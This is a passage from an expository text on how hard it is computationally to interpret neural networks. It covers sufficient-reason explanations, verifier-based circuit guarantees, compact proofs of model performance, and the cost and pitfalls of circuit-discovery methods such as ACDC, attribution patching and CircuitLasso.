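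This argument does not cover searches over larger units such as attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. As of December 2026, there appears to be no hardness proof for circuits made of heads. The definitions of Hadad and colleagues allow heads as components, but their experiments use image models. A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets of heads, but, as with the routes on a map, the number alone does not prove that the search is hard.

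## How hard is it to find which input features decide an output?

A researcher can keep the whole network and ask which input features decide the output, rather than fixing the input and removing neurons as circuit searches do. An input feature here is one entry of the input, such as a pixel or an answer on a form, whether or not the network represents it internally. If a neural network rejects a loan application, the applicant probably cares more about which answers led to the rejection than about which neurons did.

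A sufficient reason is a subset of the input features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper for having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason if no change to the rest of the paper would change the decision.

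### Three facts about an applicant

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a job and savings, or has no debt. If x₁ stands for having a job, x₂ for savings and x₃ for debt, the model computes (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues draw this function as a small ReLU network in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019).

| | No job, no savings | Savings only | Job only | Job and savings |
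|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An applicant with a job, savings and no debt gets the loan. Having no debt is a sufficient reason by itself, because every entry in the top row is 1. Having both a job and savings is another, because both entries in the last column are 1. A job or savings alone isn't enough, since applicants in debt who have only one of them don't get the loan. So {x₁, x₂} is a minimal sufficient reason, but {x₃} is the minimum because it contains only one feature.

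A network with 300 on–off input features has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of features to choose from, and a subset of ten leaves 2²⁹⁰ ways to set the rest. The circuit problem for a single input shares only the first difficulty, the large number of candidates, because checking a circuit takes one run.

### Sorting works for linear models

A linear model has no hidden layer. It adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The loan model can take this form. It adds one point for a job and one for savings, subtracts two for debt, and approves the loan if the total is zero or more.

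The applicant above has two points. Losing the job or the savings would lower the score by one point each, and going into debt would lower it by two, whatever the other answers are. So the best features to keep are the ones whose change would lower the score the most. Keeping "no debt" leaves a worst case of zero points, which is still enough. For 300 features, a computer sorts the 300 possible drops in score and keeps the features with the largest drops until the worst case passes. Barceló and colleagues prove that this always gives a smallest sufficient reason, so the problem is in P for linear models.

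In a network with a hidden layer, a feature's effect on the output can depend on the other features. In the three-neuron network that outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, turning on x₁ raises the output if x₂ is off and lowers it if x₂ is on. For multilayer ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. As with the lamp and its 100 switches, the problem is to determine whether there is a small set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same for all values of the other features.

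Even checking whether one proposed subset of features is enough to determine the output is coNP-complete for these networks. ReLU neurons can compute any logical formula, using ReLU(x + y − 1) for AND and 1 − x for NOT. The empty subset is sufficient exactly when the output never changes, so a fast way to check subsets would also let us determine whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables.

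Decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and give an answer at the end of each branch (a leaf), are of intermediate difficulty. Checking whether a subset of features decides the output is fast, because a computer can go through all the leaves compatible with those features' values, but finding a smallest such subset is NP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues use these differences to compare how interpretable the models are, though they do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of what people can understand. According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), finding a small subset of features that decides a ReLU network's output stays hard in the worst case even if the subset may be almost √n times larger than necessary, where n is the number of input features.

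### Ten hidden neurons

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites Adolfi and colleagues, among others, for this result.

Such a network can be very small. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is already hard for the second level for an ensemble of only five linear models, which decides by combining their votes. If the weights are whole numbers, a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons can compute this vote, using two neurons for each model. Each model then has a whole-number score t and votes yes when t is at least zero, so ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

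Their proof uses a puzzle about choosing numbers that add up to a target. The puzzle is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the proof does not apply to a network of ten hidden neurons with 8-bit weights. But Bassan and colleagues also prove that explaining an output remains hard when every linear model has a small fixed size and the number of models can grow. So either weights with many digits or a large number of neurons can make a network with one hidden layer hard to explain.

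Checking whether a subset of input features is a sufficient reason for an output is coNP-complete with only two linear models. This fits with the earlier paper *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), which showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether some allowed input produces an output in a given range, even for networks with one layer and one output. The results are related because checking a sufficient reason requires ruling out such an input.

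Depth may still matter for other questions. Barceló and colleagues also consider how few input features have to change to alter the output. This problem is NP-complete even for networks with a few layers. But if the weights are short, it is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under an assumption from parameterised complexity.

### When "almost always" is enough

A single unusual combination among 2²⁹⁰ can disqualify a subset that works on all the others. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore require only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when the remaining features take random values. For the applicant with a job, savings and no debt, the job alone now qualifies at δ = 0.75, because the model approves three of the four kinds of applicant who have a job.

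This relaxation makes the exact problem harder. When δ is at least 0.5 and less than 1, the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, whose hardest problems are at least as hard as everything in the polynomial hierarchy. Checking a subset requires counting how many ways of filling in the remaining features preserve the output, and that count may be extremely close to the threshold.

Checking a subset of features is easy if borderline cases don't matter. Suppose a checker must accept subsets that preserve the output at least 95% of the time and reject those that preserve it at most 90% of the time, but may give either answer in between. About 3,700 random tests then give a correct answer with 99% probability, regardless of the number of features. Finding a small subset is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a subset within a factor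 of n^(1−α) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and α is any constant above zero. Keeping all n features already gives a subset at most n times larger than the smallest, so this result rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

When exceptions are allowed, fixing an extra feature can also make a subset fail. For example, suppose the model approves an applicant with savings, no job and no debt. With no features fixed, it approves five of the eight possible applications, or 62.5%. Fixing only "no job", the subset {x₁}, lowers this to 50%. At δ = 0.6, the empty subset passes but {x₁} fails, so a search that removes features one at a time can stop before it reaches a smaller subset that passes.

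The problem is hard even for decision trees. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) cites a proof that finding a smallest subset is NP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) add in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding even a minimal subset for a tree is NP-hard when the output may sometimes change, although it is easy when the output must never change.

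### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

Random pixels rarely form a realistic image, so a subset of pixels may fail as an explanation only because of images that nobody would give the network. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that have to hold only for inputs that a second model, the detector, classifies as realistic.

Suppose that in one town everyone with a job has savings, and nobody else does. The inputs in the two middle columns of the loan table then never occur, so having a job becomes a sufficient reason by itself. Ruling out such inputs makes explanations shorter, but finding them can take far more computation. When the detector that rules them out is a neural network, finding a smallest sufficient reason becomes complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if the model being explained is a decision tree or a linear model.

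Explaining even a trivial model can require solving a hard problem about the detector. For example, a model might approve one particular application and refuse all others. A subset of that application's answers is then sufficient only if the detector labels every other application with those answers as unrealistic. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for the model therefore requires solving the same kind of problem for the detector.

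A simpler detector avoids some of this difficulty. If the model and the detector are both decision trees, Amir and colleagues prove that explanations are no harder to find than for a single tree. For linear models, however, deciding how few features must change to alter the output is in P for a single model but NP-complete when a second linear model serves as the detector.

### One subset for every input

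A bank that wants to know which questions it could drop from its form needs a global sufficient reason, a subset of features that determines the output on every input. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) find that identifying such a subset is easier than explaining a single decision for some models and harder for others.

A single decision can have very many explanations. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least 10 of its 20 features are on. If all 20 are on, any 10 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. But a model always has exactly one minimal global reason, which in this case is all 20 features.

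To see why, suppose that subsets S and T are both globally sufficient, and that two inputs agree on the features S and T share. Build a third input that takes its S features from the first input and everything else from the second. It agrees with the first input on S and with the second on T, so all three have the same output, and the shared features are sufficient by themselves. Removing features one at a time, in any order, therefore leads to the smallest global reason. For 300 features, this takes 300 checks, although each check can be hard if the model is a neural network.

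| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a subset for one input | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest subset for one input | P | NP-complete | second-level complete |
| The same, with a neural network as detector | second-level complete | second-level complete | second-level complete |
| Check a subset, or find the smallest, for all inputs | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |

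The problem gets harder for linear models because a feature with a small weight may almost never matter. If one question on a form is worth a single point, it can change the decision only when the other answers leave the applicant exactly one point short. Checking whether any combination of the other answers does this is again the puzzle of finding numbers that add up to a target.

### Eleven blocks or fifteen

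*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example where the size of a global reason depends on which inputs count. Simas trained a decision tree to recognise handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. The tree has 121 leaves and classified 76.7% of 540 held-out images correctly. Keeping the tree fixed, Simas then asked which blocks are enough to recover its predictions, right or wrong.

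The held-out images contain 510 distinct inputs. An exhaustive search through all 65,536 subsets of the 16 blocks found that 11 blocks suffice on these inputs, and that five subsets of this size work. But the blocks allow 4¹⁶ combinations, or about 4.3 billion, and the smallest subset that suffices on all of them has 15 blocks, leaving out only block 13.

Simas could test whether a subset of blocks is sufficient by comparing the tree's 7,260 pairs of leaves instead of running the tree 4.3 billion times. Each leaf covers a range of values for every block. If two leaves give different predictions and their ranges overlap on all the blocks in a subset, that subset is not sufficient. Four blocks are needed on the full set but missing from the selected 11-block subset. For each one, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

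Some of the 4.3 billion combinations do not look like plausible handwriting. If the realistic inputs include all 510 held-out ones, the number of blocks needed for realistic handwriting is between 11 and 15, but finding the exact number would require a definition of "realistic". Leaving out combinations also means there may no longer be a single smallest subset. For example, in the town where jobs and savings always go together, a bank could drop either question. Simas proves that choosing a small enough subset is second-level complete if logical circuits define both the allowed inputs and the outputs.

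The search is much easier for a fixed dataset. *Unifying Formal Explanations* measures how often two inputs from the dataset have the same output if they agree on the chosen features. Adding a feature can lower this share for a single input, as it did for the applicant without a job, but it never lowers the average over all inputs. Over the eight possible loan applications, fixing the answer about jobs raises the average from 53% to 56%. Bassan and colleagues use this property to find minimal global subsets in polynomial time for any model, including neural networks. When the dataset is fixed, they can also get within a constant factor of the smallest subset. For a single input, finding even a minimal subset remains NP-hard for neural networks. The global search is fast because it needs only one recorded output per input in the dataset, so its result covers only those inputs.

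### Models that are easier to explain

The structure of some models makes explanations easier to find. In a vote among decision trees, each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so a computer can check whether a subset of features decides the output by going through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, even for a single tree.

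Additive models pass each input feature through its own function and add up the results. As in a linear model, the most that changing one feature can shift the total toward a different output does not depend on the other features, so sorting the features by this amount gives a smallest sufficient reason. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that finding one takes polynomial time for any kind of function if each feature has only a few listed values, because a computer can try them all. If the values come from a large or continuous range, the problem is still in P when the functions are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, but it is coNP-hard when they are neural networks.

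Neural additive models of this last kind can still be practical to explain, since each network has only one input. The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a range of inputs. Working on all the features in parallel, it bounds each one's worst-case effect on the output just tightly enough to sort them. It then finds how many to keep by binary search, which takes about nine verifier calls for 300 features. The standard method for general networks takes 300 calls and guarantees only a minimal subset, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, though a smaller subset may exist. In experiments, Bassan and colleagues obtained smaller explanations in less time than with earlier algorithms.

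Additive models achieve this by excluding interactions between features. No additive model can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, as the three-neuron network does. The scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two cannot both reach a threshold that the other two both miss.

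## What does it cost to be sure that an explanation holds on every input?

The circuit of A and C in the three-neuron network worked on three inputs and failed on the fourth. Finding a small circuit that works on a single input is NP-complete. The global problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

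### How many staff does a help desk need?

Their proof is a reduction from minimum DNF tautology, a problem about logical formulas that resembles a staffing problem. Suppose a help desk describes each call by 300 yes-or-no facts. It has 1,000 employees, and each handles the calls that meet three conditions, such as "about a refund, from abroad and not urgent". Together they can handle every possible call. The manager wants to know whether 50 of them would be enough.

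There are about 10⁸⁵ possible teams of 50. Checking even one team is hard, because nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that no call is left over. The reduction turns the help desk into a network of 2,902 neurons:

- 300 input neurons, one for each fact
- 600 fact neurons, two for each fact, of which one is active when the fact is true and the other when it is false
- one control neuron, which is active only if 300 fact neurons are active
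- 2,000 staff neurons, two for each employee, of which one is active when the employee's three conditions hold and the other when both that neuron and the control neuron are active
- one output neuron, which outputs 1 if at least one employee's second neuron is active

The full network always outputs 1, because every call has at least one employee who can handle it. A circuit that does the same on every input must include the control neuron, and therefore all 600 fact neurons. With the input and output neurons, the total is 902. Each employee included in the circuit adds two more neurons, so a circuit of 1,002 neurons exists exactly when 50 employees are enough to handle every call.

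The problem is hard only because one circuit has to work for every call. For any single call, the same network is easy to explain. We can pick any employee who handles the call and keep that employee's two neurons, the 300 active fact neurons, and the input, control and output neurons. This circuit has 604 neurons, and no smaller circuit works.

It is also why an ordinary SAT solver no longer suffices. The formula for a single input is manageably short, but a formula built the same way for all inputs would need a copy of the conditions for each of the 2³⁰⁰ calls. Theorists expect that no general method can shorten it enough.

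Two solvers could take turns instead. One proposes a team that can handle every call on a list, and the other looks for a call the team cannot handle and adds it to the list. If the second solver proves that no such call exists, the team can handle every call. This may finish quickly, but in the worst case the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

Adolfi and colleagues also studied global versions of their other problems. Ablation, clamping and patching remain NP-hard and are no harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is not known whether quasi-minimal circuits remain easy to find in the global version.

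### Brackets that a simplified model gets wrong

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the difference between the local and global problems partly explains interpretability illusions, in which a simplified version of a network matches the original on test data but not on other inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows such illusions in small transformers trained on strings of brackets.

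Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. The models were always right on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, and almost always right on unfamiliar patterns. On more deeply nested strings, they were right about 75% of the time.

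The first layer seemed to compute how deeply each position was nested, and the second used this depth to find the open bracket. It did so with an attention head, which gives each position two vectors, a query and a key, and collects information from positions whose keys match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors using a common method in interpretability research, measuring them on 1,000 training strings and keeping only the few directions along which they varied most.

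The simplified model, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the best match instead of spreading its attention over several positions, had the opposite problem. It was faithful on unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. So passing one test outside the familiar data did not guarantee passing another.

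The simplified vectors captured coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for unusual strings. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original did well. In a simpler example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network could still identify an easy feature perfectly with two directions kept, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

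Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When they simplified one head that appeared to copy names from earlier in the code, the model's predictions for repeated names agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on another language. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap.

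The simplified vectors were fitted to ordinary training strings, which can explain these failures without the hardness theorem. Friedman and colleagues think that including unusual strings might reduce some of the gaps. The theorem applies to removing the gaps altogether. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always find the smallest circuit that works on every input.

### Proving something about infinitely many inputs

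A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It tries to prove that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output, or to find one that does.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether an explanation fails on some input is NP-complete. It is NP-hard because ReLU neurons can compute any logical formula. It is in NP because the network is a linear function once we know which neurons are active, so a computer can quickly find a counterexample with that pattern of activity or rule one out. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

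Verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose the inputs of the three-neuron network can take any value from 0 to 1. Then A lies between 0 and 2, and B between 0 and 1, so C = ReLU(A − 2B) is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest value of A with the smallest value of B, which never occur together.

The verifier can improve the bound by considering two cases. If B is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so A and C are also at most 1. If B is active, C equals 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1. Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier tries to split as few times as possible.

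Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

### A circuit beside its network

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to bound the difference between a circuit's output and the full network's over a continuous region of inputs. To do this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network and give both the same input.

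For example, the circuit of A and C agrees with the three-neuron network on the input (1, 0), where both output 1. But if each input may change by up to 0.1, x₁ + x₂ can reach 1.2. The circuit then outputs 1.2 and the network 0.8. A verifier could prove that the two outputs stay within 0.5 of each other in this region, but not within 0.3.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and on a network for runway images (TaxiNet). They took the architectures from earlier verification research, including the competition. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. A convolutional filter detects the same pattern at every position in an image.

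They compared two searches that both started from the full network and removed components one at a time as long as the outputs stayed close enough. One search checked the outputs on sampled images, while the other required a proof that the outputs stayed close enough for every input in a small region around those images.

| Dataset | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
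|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the search with proofs hold over the region. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, but finding them took between 2,000 and 18,000 times as long. A circuit fails if it is wrong on even one input in the region, so the low percentages for the sampled circuits do not mean that they are usually wrong.

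A circuit can also depend on which values replace the activations of the removed components. Hadad and colleagues therefore tested circuits against every value these activations could take over a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed. All the circuits that the verifier had checked during the search passed, and they took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. Under certain conditions, checking changes to the inputs and to the removed activations together makes faithfulness monotonic, so the search ends with a minimal circuit.

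These guarantees are stronger than local faithfulness because they cover infinitely many inputs, but they are not global because those inputs are all close to the chosen images. A circuit certified around one batch of traffic signs could still be wrong on another batch.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

A good explanation can greatly reduce the computation needed to prove something about every input. Simas describes a controller that reads eight on–off sensors and decides whether to brake, steer or continue. If the controller's construction shows that the decision depends on only two of the sensors, we can remove the other six without testing all 256 combinations of readings. But if the controller is an arbitrary logical circuit, even checking whether one sensor can be removed is coNP-complete.

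*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure understanding. If a network has finitely many possible inputs, anyone can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a similar result with less work. The paper estimates a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out, and compares this with how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the real accuracy.

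Researchers trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention head, no MLP layers and only 8,320 weights. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one of the transformers and found that it attended most to the largest number and copied that number to the output. The others worked the same way. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, while its position had almost no effect.

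| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| The structure of the attention head | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The mechanism as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof with 34 million operations works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the largest and last numbers are fixed. If the network is right when all the other positions hold one number, and also right when they all hold another, it is right when they hold a mixture of the two. So the proof only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 262,144 ways to choose them, and the proof assumes the worst order for each.

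The shortest proof in the table also uses the fact that small numbers receive little attention. It assumes that they all interfere as badly as the worst of them, rather than checking each one separately. The guarantee depends heavily on how the worst cases are combined. An early version guaranteed only 34.9% because it added the worst cases of two parts of the calculation, although they required different values for the same number. Separating out the part that depended on the shared number raised the guarantee to 70.2% for about the same amount of work.

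Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally used more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for transformers that fitted the explanation more closely. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation is incomplete, even if the network is almost always right.

### When small errors add up

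A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. In these transformers, attention depends on a product of four matrices that is almost a single pattern. The main pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,800, and the next has a strength of about 13. Replacing the product with its main pattern therefore causes only a small error.

When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless. The only way they knew to show that the errors stay small was to multiply the full matrices, which makes the proof longer. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

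This problem is worse in deep networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by a constant K times the error before it, plus any new error from that layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, more than 4,000 times the error from one layer, though the real error could be tiny.

Researchers have extended compact proofs to a few other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare explanations of networks that combine elements of a group. The paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier explanations did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) used a proof to show how a ReLU layer helps a network add numbers as on a clock face, which earlier work had left unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations*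 (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to judge how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The construction treats each feature separately, so it produces an error whenever several features affect the same neuron.

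In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron and token then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but its bound for the whole model is still too weak to guarantee anything.

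### One layer of a language model at a time

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to larger language models, but only to one layer at a time. It studies SAEs and transcoders, which use sparse features to reproduce the output of an MLP layer. Researchers often interpret these substitutes in place of the model, so it matters whether their outputs stay close to the layer's when the input changes.

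They first looked for changes in wording that altered the active features. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only roughly 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest SAE features unchanged. For an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the figure was about 15. This kind of search cannot rule out worse cases than the ones it finds.

Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to bound how much a substitute could differ from the corresponding part of GPT-2 over a continuous region of activations. In layer 1, the SAE's output was typically within 1 of the real activation in every coordinate. Rewording the input changed the activations by similar amounts, so even this error was not negligible. The bounds were worse in later layers. Direct searches also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only reason.

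Training an SAE with verification in mind reduced the error bound in layer 6 by about 90%, and the SAE used fewer features. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. The instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

The same method works on substitutes for individual layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. But verifiers cannot yet handle even GPT-2 as a whole. Ladner and Althoff built each region from the activations of sampled sentences, so it may miss some activations that a change in wording could produce.

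One proposal is to verify each block of the model separately and then link the results. This works only if every possible output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. In a test on layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was about five times too small to meet this condition.

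## What do practical circuit searches find, and what do they cost?

Verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model, so researchers use heuristics to search for circuits in one. Heuristics are fast and often give useful answers, but they do not guarantee the smallest circuit, or even a faithful one.

The components in these searches are usually attention heads and whole MLP layers, and each connection carries one component's output to another's input. A model has far fewer connections than weights, but the number is still large. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 in Gemma 2 2B, with each attention head divided into four parts.

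### From 79,000 runs to three passes

The simplest heuristic removes one connection at a time. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated it in 2023 in a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC removes a connection, runs the network again, and leaves the connection out if the output changed by less than a chosen threshold. It then tries the next connection, with the earlier removals still in place. For Gemma 2 2B, this means about 79,000 runs for each prompt. On a chip that processes 100 prompts per second, a search with 1,000 prompts would take nine days.

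Exact activation patching takes about as much computation. It replaces one connection's activation with the one it has on a counterfactual prompt and leaves the rest of the network intact. The counterfactual prompt differs from the original in some detail that changes the right answer. The resulting change in the output is the connection's effect, and the connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

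Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect = (counterfactual activation − original activation) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope for every activation. Adding one run on each of the two prompts makes three passes, however many connections there are, so the nine-day search would take about a minute.

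The estimate can be poor because a slope describes only small changes, and patching often makes large ones. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the slopes at several points between the original and the counterfactual. One version moves the whole input from one prompt to the other in steps. Another moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions using five steps. The table shows roughly how much computation each method needs for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The last row is a method based on regression.

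| Method | Passes per prompt | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 79,000 | Reconsidering earlier removals |
| Exact activation patching | 79,000 | Effects of changing several connections together |
| Attribution patching | 3 | Also accuracy for large changes |
| EAP-IG, inputs | about 5 forward and 5 backward | Also the separation between one connection's effect and the others' |
| EAP-IG, activations | about 130 forward and 130 backward | The same as exact patching, with some error |
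| CircuitLasso | 1, then a regression | Interventions on the network |

Other methods learn a gate for each connection. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original model's. This takes combinations of connections into account, but the method Mueller and colleagues tested needed so much memory that they could run it only on the two smallest of their four language models.

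### What the slopes miss

The three-neuron network shows how these estimates can go wrong. It computes C = ReLU(A − 2B) and outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. The original input in this example is (1, 1), where A = 2, B = 1 and the output is 0. The counterfactual is (1, 0), where A = 1, B = 0 and the output is 1.

| | Effect of patching A | Effect of patching B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 2 |
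| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | −1 | 2 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0 | 2 |

On input (1, 1), the output neuron's total before the ReLU is exactly zero, where software conventionally sets the ReLU's slope to zero. Attribution patching therefore assigns zero effect to both neurons, although patching B raises the output from 0 to 2. At any point between the two inputs, the output neuron is active, and its slopes are 1 for A and −2 for B. Averaging slopes from those points gives the correct effect for B.

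The input version of EAP-IG still gives A the wrong score. When the whole input moves, B falls and the output neuron becomes active, so A appears to matter, but the neuron stays off if only A changes. The version that moves activations avoids this mistake by keeping B fixed while it changes A.

Even the exact effects of patching each neuron alone do not show what happens when both change. Patching A alone does nothing and patching B alone adds 2, but patching both adds 1. Any method that scores connections separately has this problem, however accurate the scores are.

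### Predicting activations instead of changing them

CircuitLasso does not intervene on the network at all. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the model once on each prompt and record the activations. They then use linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

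X contains the recorded activations, and each entry of A is the strength of one possible connection. As in dictionary learning, the penalty on absolute values pushes most entries to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit. Later components cannot predict earlier ones, so the direction of every connection is known in advance.

CircuitLasso needs no backward pass, but the compute for its regression grows with the square of the number of activations. EAP-IG reprocesses every token in each extra pass. CircuitLasso therefore saves the most time when prompts are long and the researcher examines only a few places in the network.

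The main weakness of regression is that a good predictor need not be a cause. Suppose neurons P and Q always have the same activation, but only P connects to the output. Regression can't distinguish them, but patching Q would show that it has no effect on the output. Yin and colleagues therefore describe their result as a skeleton of dependencies and warn against reading their strengths as exact causal effects.

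### Four meanings of "minimal"

Finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard for MLPs, so fast searches return circuits that may not be the smallest. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a six-component network. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components are on. Its output always equals the input x₂, because v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, and v₆ is never on.

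| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Example | Tests for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component | All six | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | v₁ to v₅ | Up to n(n + 1)/2 |
| Minimal | Removing any set of components | v₂ and v₄ | n, if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit |
| Minimum | No smaller circuit is faithful | v₁ | Exponentially many in the worst case |

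A search that starts with all six components and removes one at a time can remove only v₆, which is never on. Every other component is on for some input, and removing it changes whether the number of active components is odd or even. The search therefore stops at five components, although v₁ alone would be enough.

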